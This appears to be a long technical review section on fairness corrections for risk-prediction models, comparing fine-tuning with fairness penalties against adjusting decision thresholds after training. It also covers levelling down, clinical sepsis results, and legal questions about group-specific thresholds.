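A fairness measure that takes the largest gap between any two groups can depend on a handful of people. *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations* (2026) used such a measure to test several risk models on members of Virginia's public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The test set included 53 Native American members, and the published rates imply that 15 of them were actual positives. One model caught 13 of the 15, but only by flagging 48 of the 53. Two others caught 3 each.

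### Face images and COVID-19 tests

Maheshwari and Perrot (2022) tested their method, *FairGrad*, on a larger dataset with a neural network. (Wang and Yang later used the same name for an unrelated method of resolving conflicts between gradients.) Maheshwari and Perrot's method starts with equal weight on every case. After each batch, it measures how well each group is doing, then raises the weight of the disadvantaged groups and lowers that of the advantaged ones in proportion to the gap. The loss is otherwise ordinary cross-entropy, so unlike the Drexel fairness loss, it rewards correct predictions throughout training.

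They fine-tuned ResNet-18 on the 23,708 faces in UTKFace, with race as the sensitive attribute. One task was to predict gender with equal flagging rates, and the other was to predict age with equalised odds. They measured the gap as the average distance between each group's rate and the overall rate. The figures are means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Accuracy | Gap |
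|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Ordinary | 0.869 ± 0.008 | 0.045 ± 0.007 |
| Gender | FairGrad | 0.840 ± 0.009 | 0.011 ± 0.006 |
| Age | Ordinary | 0.687 ± 0.008 | 0.084 ± 0.009 |
| Age | FairGrad | 0.649 ± 0.008 | 0.051 ± 0.006 |

In the gender task, FairGrad removed three quarters of the gap and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. In the age task, it removed only 40% of the gap and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. These changes are several times the standard deviations, so they are much more reliable than any of the clinical results.

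The size of the loss partly reflects how Maheshwari and Perrot select models. In their experiments they train many versions of each model and keep the fairest one whose validation accuracy is within 3 points of the best. If they followed this rule here too, one would expect losses of about 3 points, regardless of the smallest loss needed to close the gap. The rule works like the tolerance in the Drexel method, but is applied after training instead of during it. On their other datasets, most of them tabular, FairGrad usually lost less than 2 points compared with ordinary training, and at most 4. No method they tried was consistently best on both accuracy and fairness.

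The face experiment doesn't test weight transfer. Both versions start from a general image-recognition network, so neither begins with an accurate classifier for gender or age.

A clinical study with larger test sets reports an even smaller loss. *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* (2023) used adversarial training to reduce differences between ethnic groups in a model that predicts COVID-19. AUROC rose in one of four hospital groups, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.003 to 0.010 in the other two.

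The gain in fairness was also mostly minimal, and a method that hardly changes the gap between groups can be expected to reduce predictive performance very little. At the hospitals used for prospective validation, the standard deviation of TPR across ethnic groups fell from 0.039 to 0.022. At each of the other three, it fell by 0.001, for example from 0.049 to 0.048. The standard deviation of FPR fell more at one of these three, from 0.051 to 0.039, and didn't change at another.

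### Levelling down

The gap can shrink in several ways, with different effects on the people in each group. In the invented example from the beginning, with 1,000 patients in group A and 200 in group B, the model starts with a higher TPR and a lower FPR for A. All four outcomes below have an EOD of 0.

| Outcome | Group A: TPR, FPR | Group B: TPR, FPR | Overall: TPR, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.65, 0.30 | 0.76, 0.22 |
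| B rises to A's level | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| They meet in between | 0.76, 0.22 | 0.76, 0.22 | 0.76, 0.22 |
| A falls to B's level | 0.65, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.30 |
| Both get worse | 0.60, 0.35 | 0.60, 0.35 | 0.60, 0.35 |

Philosophers and lawyers use the term *levelling down* for reaching equality by making the better-off worse off. In the fourth row, the change harms A's patients without helping anyone. The last row is worse still, because both groups would prefer the original model.

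*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the standard approach of choosing the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness measure tends to produce levelling down. These measures require equality without specifying how to reach it. If a classifier already does about as well as it can for the worse-served group, the only way to equalise is to do worse for the other group.

Maheshwari and Perrot prove a result that illustrates this. Suppose the best possible model for group B still gets 30% of B wrong, and the same model gets only 10% of A wrong. Equal error rates then require getting at least 30% of A wrong too. Even a model trained only on B is still right about 90% of A, so the optimiser has to give A's cases a negative weight, which makes errors on them reduce the training loss. FairGrad allows negative weights for this reason, and Maheshwari and Perrot connect them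 with levelling down.

In the Drexel method, a tolerance of 2 points would rule out bringing A down to B's level, because doing so lowers overall TPR by almost 11 points. The same limit protects a small group much less, as the section on limiting performance showed.

**Image classifiers.** *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus et al., 2022) found the outcome in the last row of the table in practice. It tested a range of fairness methods, including oversampling, adversarial training and penalties on the TPR gap. The tests used CelebA with gender as the attribute, and results were averaged over 13 labels such as eyeglasses. All the existing methods reduced accuracy for both men and women compared with the uncorrected network. They narrowed the gap because the better-served group lost more. All but one also lowered the TPR.

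Their explanation starts by splitting each group's error into three parts: noise in the labels (N), error because the model is too simple (B, for bias) and error because the model learned from one particular sample (V, for variance). The expected gap in error between groups a and b is then

|(N_a + B_a + V_a) − (N_b + B_b + V_b)|

With a simple model, N and B are much larger than V. Both show up as errors on the training data, so a penalty computed on that data can measure the gap and shift errors from one group to the other. In a large image network that has memorised its training data, only V is left, and the penalty has no training errors to rebalance. It can still narrow the gap by pushing the network towards random guessing, for example by adding noise to the gradients.

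Zietlow and colleagues argue that when a paper reports lower accuracy and a smaller gap between groups, researchers have wrongly assumed that one group lost accuracy so that the other could gain it. They recommend reporting the error of the worst-off group, which improves only if the classifier becomes more accurate for that group.

They also propose generating extra training images by blending a face with similar ones that share its label. With 10,000 real training images, this raised accuracy in the worse-served gender from 85.7% to 85.9% and slightly raised overall accuracy. The TPR gap, however, widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so anyone judging by the gap would have rejected the better model. A harder test used 160,000 images and four groups, defined by gender and by the label itself, with extra images generated for whichever group was doing worst. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points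 in exchange for a rise in the worst group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% and a drop in the TPR gap from 22.0 to 12.3 points.

**Clinical models.** The largest clinical study of fairness penalties found a great deal of damage within groups. The bias-variance argument is reassuring for a logistic regression with 15 weights, which makes many errors on its training data, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* makes an exception for models that aren't flexible enough to treat the groups differently. But neither argument rules out levelling down in a small model.

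Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, found that fairness penalties nearly always reduced predictive performance within groups. They trained neural networks on three databases: 198,644 patients at Stanford, 26,170 intensive-care patients and over 8 million hospital admissions from insurance claims. They predicted outcomes such as death, a long stay and readmission within 30 days, and grouped patients by race, sex and age. For each of the 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute, they tested six kinds of penalty at ten strengths.

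In one extreme case, a penalty reduced differences in predicted readmission risk between age groups from 0.041 to 0.001, but it also greatly reduced AUROC in every group. In another, the strongest penalty for equalising scores between men and women who were readmitted left a larger difference than no penalty (0.0069 against 0.0056).

Pfohl and colleagues' penalties are much stricter than the Drexel one because they compare the groups' scores as a whole, without reference to a threshold. Meeting equalised odds in that sense requires equal TPRs and FPRs at every threshold, so each group must have the same ROC curve and the same AUROC. Without a penalty, the Stanford readmission model had an AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients and 0.80 for the best-served group. If the records don't allow much better predictions for Black patients, equality requires lowering everyone else's AUROC towards 0.66.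 Equalising the rates at one threshold doesn't require the rest of the curves to match. Pfohl and colleagues also trained with the penalty from the start instead of fine-tuning an accurate model, and some of their penalties were very strong. Their results are a reason to check for damage within groups, but they don't predict how much the Drexel method will cause.

### Who lost in the sepsis study

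The abstract of the TLFO paper criticises earlier methods for "neglecting the performance impact on individual groups". Yet the sepsis paper, the addiction paper and the 2025 paper all report gaps without giving either group's TPR or FPR, or indicating which group had the higher rates.

The published figures for the 2024 sepsis model allow a partial reconstruction of how each group's FPR changed. If the overall TPR stayed the same, the overall FPR must have risen by about 4.5 points, as the section on limiting performance showed. White patients make up 84% of the survivors, and the FPR gap fell from 6.4 points to 1.5. Only four combinations of changes in the groups' FPRs fit these figures.

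| Non-White FPR before, relative to White | Non-White FPR after, relative to White | Change for White survivors | Change for non-White survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 points higher | 1.5 points higher | +5.3 | +0.4 |
| 6.4 points higher | 1.5 points lower | +5.8 | −2.1 |
| 6.4 points lower | 1.5 points lower | +3.8 | +8.7 |
| 6.4 points lower | 1.5 points higher | +3.3 | +11.2 |

The group that began with fewer false alarms gets more of them in every row, so some levelling down must have happened. Only one row shows fewer false alarms for any group.

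The same reasoning applies to the patients who died. If the overall TPR stays the same, closing a 7-point gap moves the TPR by about 6 points for non-White patients and by about 1 point in the opposite direction for White patients. The TPR rises for whichever group had the lower TPR to begin with.

The two gaps often have the same sign, because a group with higher scores gets both more correct flags and more false alarms. If non-White patients had the higher scores, the fine-tuned model would have missed about 17 more of the 292 non-White patients who died, with little change in their false alarms. That would be a poor result for the group the correction was presumably meant to help. If non-White patients had the lower scores, the fine-tuned model would have caught about 17 more of those deaths but raised the false alarm rate among non-White survivors by 9 to 11 points. A hospital might welcome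 the second outcome and reject the first, but the published EOD is 0.008 in both cases. Reporting each group's TPR and FPR for each model would have shown which outcome occurred.

None of the three papers reports calibration either, meaning how closely the scores match actual risks. A fine-tuning loss without cross-entropy does not penalise poor calibration. This may not matter to a clinic that only uses the flags, but one that shows doctors a patient's risk as a percentage would have to recalibrate the fair model and check it in each group. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025), retraining a model that predicts prolonged opioid use improved its overall performance, but disparities remained for high-risk groups such as patients with previous exposure to opioids, and calibration errors led the model to underestimate risk. The study didn't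 test any fairness method, so it shows only that a model's overall performance can improve while its performance for a group remains poor.

### Whether fairness has to cost accuracy

Some researchers dispute that there is much of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied programmes that have to decide who gets a limited resource. They extended their earlier work on social services meant to keep people out of jail in Los Angeles to several other policy areas. They found the trade-offs "negligible in practice" across policy areas, over time, and for different amounts of resources and sizes of protected groups.

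This conflicts less with Pfohl and colleagues' findings than it seems to. A programme with 500 places only has to choose 500 people well. Many people just above and below the cut-off have nearly the same estimated risk, so swapping some of them changes the mix of groups a lot but the number of correct choices very little. Pfohl and colleagues required the scores to match everywhere, including among patients with very different risks. The Drexel method is closer to the programme's case because it equalises the rates at one threshold.

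The loss also depends on the size of the gap. Under the square-root rule from the section on tolerances, the loss from removing a gap grows with the square of the gap, so correcting a small one should barely reduce performance. The 2025 sepsis results fit this rule. Reducing EOD between the sexes by 0.021 lowered AUROC by 0.001, while reducing it between races by 0.054 lowered AUROC by 0.016. The addiction results don't fit, since similar reductions for race and sex lowered AUROC by 0.001 and 0.006 respectively, but differences that small could easily be noise.

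If the original model was poorly tuned, fairness can also appear to require no loss of accuracy. A search over all the training settings may find a model that is both fairer and more accurate. The gain in accuracy then comes from the search, and the same search without a fairness goal might have found an even more accurate model.

Published successes are weak evidence of how much predictive performance a classifier usually loses when it is made fairer. Of the 35 healthcare studies that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed, 30 reported that their method worked, including every study that intervened in the data or the training. The researchers in each study judged their own success, with no common threshold, and none consulted patients or clinicians about how large a reduction would matter. Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect that publication bias contributed to the high success rate.

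Whether a loss is avoidable depends mostly on why the model does worse for one group. In Morgenstern and Roth's college example, a model that takes the applicant's school into account can be more accurate for city students without harming anyone else. But if a hospital has fewer or poorer measurements for some patients, reweighting the existing features won't supply the missing information. Equal error rates then require worse predictions for the other patients, unless the hospital collects better data on the group it serves badly. Zietlow and colleagues recommend using held-out data to find the group with the highest error, then gathering more examples from it.

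## Comparison with adjusting decision thresholds after training

A hospital with an accurate model may not need to fine-tune it. It can leave the weights unchanged and use a different decision threshold for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this correction in 2016, in the paper that introduced equalised odds. It takes seconds to compute and needs no surrogate, penalty or tolerance. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that this method is both the simplest and the best way to equalise error rates.

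### Two thresholds in a small example

Suppose a model's scores match the true risks in both groups, so that, for example, 80% of the patients in each group who score 0.8 are actual positives.

| Score | A: positives | A: negatives | B: positives | B: negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90 | 8 | 72 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the model flags only the patients in the top row. The TPR is 0.80 in A and 0.50 in B, and the FPR is 0.16 in A and 0.05 in B. The model makes 65 errors, of which 40 are missed cases and 25 are false alarms.

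Lowering B's threshold to 0.3 makes the model flag B's middle row too, which raises B's TPR to 0.80, the same as A's. This adds 12 true positives and 18 false positives, so the model makes 71 errors instead of 65.

This doesn't satisfy equalised odds yet, because the FPR is 0.24 in B and 0.16 in A. No threshold for B gives a TPR of 0.80 with fewer false alarms, so matching both rates exactly at that TPR means making A's predictions worse. The hospital could ignore the scores of about 13% of A's patients and flag 80% of those patients at random. A's TPR would stay at 0.80 and its FPR would rise to 0.24, for a total of about 81 errors. No other rule that uses only these scores and the group can satisfy equalised odds with fewer errors.

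*Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (2019) calls random decisions capricious if each person gets one draw and exploitable if people can try again. Random decisions are often unnecessary if a small gap is permitted. In this example, a limit of 0.09 on each gap would be enough to avoid them.

### Why thresholds are hard to beat in theory

Cruz and Hardt prove that if scores match true risks in every group, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is the same for all groups. This threshold equals the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss, which is 0.5 when the two are equally bad. Changing it for one group never lowers the expected loss, so the comparison depends on whether another method can reach the same fairness with a smaller increase in expected loss.

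For demographic parity and for equal TPRs, *The cost of fairness in classification* derives the most accurate rule for any given trade-off. Under demographic parity, the rule makes the same correction as in Song and colleagues' theorem, and flags a person if

risk > c + λ(q − s)

Here c is the ordinary threshold, q is the person's probability of belonging to the over-flagged group and s is that group's share of the population. If the attribute is an input, q is either 1 or 0, so with c = 0.5, s = 0.5 and λ = 0.2 the threshold is 0.6 for the over-flagged group and 0.4 for the other. If the attribute isn't an input, a person who is 90% likely to belong to the over-flagged group faces a threshold of 0.58 with the same values. For equal TPRs, the correction multiplies the risk instead of shifting the threshold, but it still reduces to one threshold per group when the attribute is an input.

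Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, extend the result to equalised odds. They start from the most accurate classifier and find which decisions to reverse. Reversing a decision about someone with a risk of 0.55 loses 0.10 correct predictions on average (0.55 − 0.45), while reversing one at a risk of 0.90 loses 0.80. A person's *bias score* is the effect of the reversal on the gap between groups, divided by this loss. With equalised odds, each person has two bias scores, one for the TPR gap and one for the FPR gap. The best rule reverses every decision for which a weighted sum of the two scores exceeds 1. Developers only have to fit the two weights on validation data.

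One condition for these results is that the scores are close to the true risks. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) shows that the average distance between the two limits the extra error. If the scores are calibrated within each group, the corrected classifier is the best that can be derived from them, even when they are far from the true risks. Chen, Klochkov and Liu find that errors in their estimated probabilities reduce accuracy, whereas the risk of exceeding the permitted gap depends on the size of the validation set.

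The second condition is that the attribute is available at decision time, or that the developers can estimate it well. Chen, Klochkov and Liu estimate it with a model that predicts both the outcome and the attribute. This worked well on CelebA photographs. On the task of recognising big noses, their method cut the larger gap between men and women from 44.9 points to 1.7, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.2%. A training method designed for this kind of data left a gap of 5.0 points, with 82.9% accuracy.

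The method did much worse on COMPAS. Accuracy fell sharply, and under demographic parity the gaps on test data differed noticeably from the limits set on validation data. The researchers blame the small size of the dataset, which had 5,278 people in their version, though the two Drexel datasets are only about twice as large.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt tested whether adjusting thresholds also performs best in practice. They thought earlier comparisons were flawed in two ways. Researchers usually set thresholds to reach exact equality, while they let the competing methods leave a small gap, which preserved more accuracy. The competing methods also often started from a different, better model.

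To fix the first problem, they wrote a linear programme that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. For the second, they invented *unprocessing*, which takes a model trained for fairness and chooses the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's underlying scores are, and new thresholds can then make the same model fair again.

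They used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each, and a medical survey of 49,075 people. The sensitive attribute was race. They ran each census task once with four racial groups and once with the two largest, which made eleven scenarios with the medical survey. In each scenario they trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods, or 1,000 models. Four of the methods were standard classifiers. The other 16 combined a classifier with a fairness method that acts before or during training, including the reductions method that Wang and Yang used for comparison.

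In every scenario, they picked the single model with the most accurate unprocessed scores and adjusted its thresholds. The adjusted model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. Computing the thresholds took a few seconds, while training with the reductions method took 10 to 100 times as long as training an ordinary model.

Training for fairness was sometimes useful, though. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the model with the best scores came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing time may have helped these models. Some of the tests were also easy. With two racial groups, the best unconstrained models had gaps below 0.1 on four of the five census tasks and below 0.01 on two.

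Savani and colleagues found that fine-tuning beats post-processing. Cruz and Hardt's findings conflict with that result, and their comparison is much larger and better controlled. No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared.

Cruz and Hardt's results don't settle the comparison for the Drexel models. None of the 20 methods starts from an accurate model's weights. The medical survey gave the widest confidence intervals, and it has about five times as many people as either Drexel dataset. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that scores learned from less data may be further from the true risks, in which case adjusting thresholds might no longer be the best correction. They also didn't test images or text. But no model based on logistic regression came close to the best results on the census tasks, so a hospital with enough data might gain more from a better classifier than from any fairness method.

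### A rough estimate for the sepsis model

Wang and Yang compared fine-tuning only with methods that act during training, but one can guess from the published sepsis figures how adjusting thresholds would perform. The original model's gaps were 7.1 points in TPR and 6.4 in FPR. If both gaps have the same sign, meaning that the model flags one group more often both among patients who died and among those who survived, then moving the threshold for non-White patients alone would shrink both gaps.

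Changing the threshold for non-White patients might nearly close both the TPR and FPR gaps in the sepsis model, if their ROC curve has a slope similar to the model's overall curve. The model uses the threshold closest to the ideal corner of the ROC plot, where TPR is 1 and FPR is 0. At that point on a smooth curve, TPR changes by FPR/(1 − TPR) points for each point of FPR. For the sepsis model this is about 0.329/0.285, or 1.15, which is close to the ratio of the TPR gap to the FPR gap, 1.11.

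Adjusting thresholds would change about 100 of the hospital's 9,349 decisions. Overall accuracy would rise by about 0.6 points if non-White patients were over-flagged and fall by about the same amount if they were under-flagged, whereas fine-tuning lowered it by 3.8 points. Adjusting thresholds would also leave the AUROC within each group unchanged.

If the gaps have opposite signs, moving one group's threshold closes one gap but widens the other, which makes fine-tuning much more useful. The Drexel papers don't give the signs, so anyone with the data should try adjusting thresholds before fine-tuning.

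### Where correction after training fails

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases in which an accurate fair classifier exists but correction after training does no better than guessing. In one version, half of the population has a positive outcome. The sensitive attribute matches the outcome for 95% of people, and a single other feature matches the outcome for 90%.

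The most accurate rule follows the attribute and ignores the feature, because the attribute is right more often when the two disagree. This rule flags everyone in one group and nobody in the other. A correction based only on these decisions and the attribute can't distinguish between people in the same group. To satisfy equalised odds, it has to treat everyone alike, and it is then wrong half the time. A rule that follows the feature would satisfy equalised odds and be right for 90% of people.

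This failure comes from discarding the scores. In the group where positives are common, the true risk is 0.99 for people with the feature and 0.68 for people without it. In the other group, the risks are 0.32 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second would flag exactly the people with the feature, which is the accurate fair rule.

Woodworth and colleagues' second case is harder to work around. They restrict the model to a few features or to small weights, so the most accurate permitted model drops the weaker feature altogether. Its scores then don't use that feature, and no choice of threshold can recover the lost information. They conclude that, in general, fairness has to be part of training. Cruz and Hardt knew of these cases but found none among their 11,000 models.

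Any simple model can have a milder version of the problem. Adjusting thresholds never changes how the model ranks patients within a group. If the weights suit the majority and rank minority patients badly, as in the opening college example, only retraining can improve the ranking. Fine-tuning can do this, but the Drexel penalty doesn't reward it. The fair sepsis model had a lower overall AUROC than the original, so the original is probably the better starting point for adjusting thresholds too.

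Corrections after training can also go wrong because of how people set them up. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) applied six of them to 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, as if the college had bought its model from a vendor and couldn't change it. The task was to predict who would finish their programme. The six methods moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already advantaged, because the researchers' implementations treated small groups as disadvantaged and large ones as advantaged. International students, for example, consistently had the highest predicted success rates. Small marginalised groups remained badly served. A developer could avoid choosing the wrong group to help by measuring each group's TPR and FPR.

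### Using the attribute at decision time

Separate thresholds require the hospital to know each patient's group when it makes the decision. The main practical advantage of fine-tuning is that it requires patients' groups only during training, to compute the penalty. Afterwards, one formula and one threshold apply to everyone.

The sepsis model lacks this advantage because race is one of its 15 features. In a logistic regression, a weight on race has the same effect as a separate threshold. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds of one group flags the same people as lowering that group's log-odds threshold by 0.4. The weight was close to zero before and after fine-tuning, so the developers could probably have removed race from the model with little loss.

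The distinction can matter legally because a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the American statute on employment discrimination, forbids employers to use "different cutoff scores" by race, sex or religion on employment-related tests, even to help a disadvantaged group. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) contrast this with European Union law, which leaves more room for such remedies. They then ask whether a network trained with a fairness penalty avoids separate thresholds or infers the group from other features and applies separate thresholds anyway.

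They trained image networks on CelebA with a penalty on the squared difference between the groups' average scores, which is closely related to the Drexel penalty. They used 72 combinations of task and sensitive attribute, with 12 penalty strengths for each. Then they froze each network and tested how well a linear classifier could recover the sensitive attribute from the network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 combinations, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to recover, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict attractiveness, the accuracy of recovering gender rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

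They also built a network that explicitly uses group membership. One output performs the task and the other predicts the group. After training, they add a multiple of the second output to the first, merging the two so that the finished network has the same structure as an ordinary one. This network offered about the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness as the network trained with a penalty, and on some tasks the two made very similar decisions. They could also identify people whom the penalised network rejected but would have accepted if their apparent gender had been different. They conclude that networks trained with a penalty treat people differently by group and are probably unlawful in many American settings. This is a legal argument by computer scientists, and it concerns demographic parity, not equalised odds.

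The mathematics of the Drexel penalty suggests that fine-tuning does something similar. Each step mostly changes the weights of features on which the two groups' borderline patients differ. The change in a patient's score therefore measures how much more the patient resembles one group's borderline patients than the other's, which makes it a crude estimate of group membership.

In the sepsis data the estimate is probably poor, because blood pressure and organ failure scores predict race much less accurately than a photograph predicts gender. A poor estimate may help in court, but it makes the correction less precise. A White patient whose readings are more typical of non-White patients gets the adjustment meant for that group, and a non-White patient with atypical readings does not. Developers can check how closely the adjustment follows race by subtracting each patient's old log-odds from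 the new ones and testing how well the difference predicts race. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the model hardly uses race by proxy, and one near 1 would mean that it effectively applies separate thresholds by race.

### Methods that combine the two

Combining training and later correction goes back at least to Woodworth and colleagues, who proposed training with a fairness constraint on half of the data and correcting the remaining gap on the other half. The sepsis dataset is too small for this. Each half would contain about 146 non-White deaths, so the standard error of that group's TPR would be nearly 4 percentage points, and the second step would mostly correct noise.

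*FairML* (2024), a software package, follows fair training with a search over 99 thresholds. It uses one threshold for everyone, to avoid favouring any group, and limits the loss of accuracy to 5%. A similar search would suit the Drexel models, whose developers chose the threshold without considering fairness. *FedFACT* (2025), a method for organisations that train a model together without pooling their data, has one version that acts during training and one that acts afterwards. The paper recommends using both, because only training can remove bias from a network's internal representations, while later adjustment takes less computation.

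The method in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is closer to fine-tuning. It freezes an accurate model and trains a second one, the adjuster, whose output it adds to the first model's log-odds. COMMOD, described earlier, multiplies the log-odds instead. The adjuster's loss has a fairness penalty and a term that keeps the new predictions close to the old ones. This second term doesn't need the true outcomes, but a fairness penalty for equalised odds does.

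They prove that in linear regression with a convex penalty, this method produces the same model as training for accuracy and fairness together. On Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset, its trade-off between accuracy and fairness was comparable to that of adversarial debiasing. The closeness term also adds a smooth penalty for moving each patient's score away from the original, which the Drexel loss lacks.

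Other methods leave the model untouched and change its input. *Fairness Reprogramming* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds the same trained pattern to every image or text, which gives a network false evidence of the person's group and masks the real evidence. This can't work for a logistic regression, because adding a constant to the input shifts everyone's log-odds equally. *CAFP* (2026) runs the model twice for each person, on counterfactual versions of the input, and averages the outputs. It doesn't need group labels at decision time. This method would change the sepsis model's predictions very little, because that model puts only a tiny weight on race.

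Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, let users choose the trade-off after training. They train two sets of weights for the same network, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for accuracy and fairness together, and make predictions with a mixture:

θ = (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂

For each batch they draw a random α between 0 and 1 and multiply the fairness penalty by it, so that every mixture learns its own trade-off. Afterwards a user can pick any α without retraining. On four census datasets and CelebA, the mixtures did about as well as 20 networks trained separately, each with a different penalty. Most of the results concern demographic parity. Training took 36% longer than for a single network, and the method stores twice as many weights. On one census task it took 4.25 seconds, against about 353 for 100 separate models. (The abstract swaps the timings of the two methods.)

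A hospital could similarly adjust the balance between accuracy and fairness in the Drexel models without further training, by taking a weighted average of the performance-optimised model's 15 weights and the fair model's. Because cross-entropy is convex in these weights, the mixed model's loss is never higher than the same weighted average of the two models' losses. This guarantee doesn't extend to the gap between groups, so the developers would have to measure that gap for each mixture.
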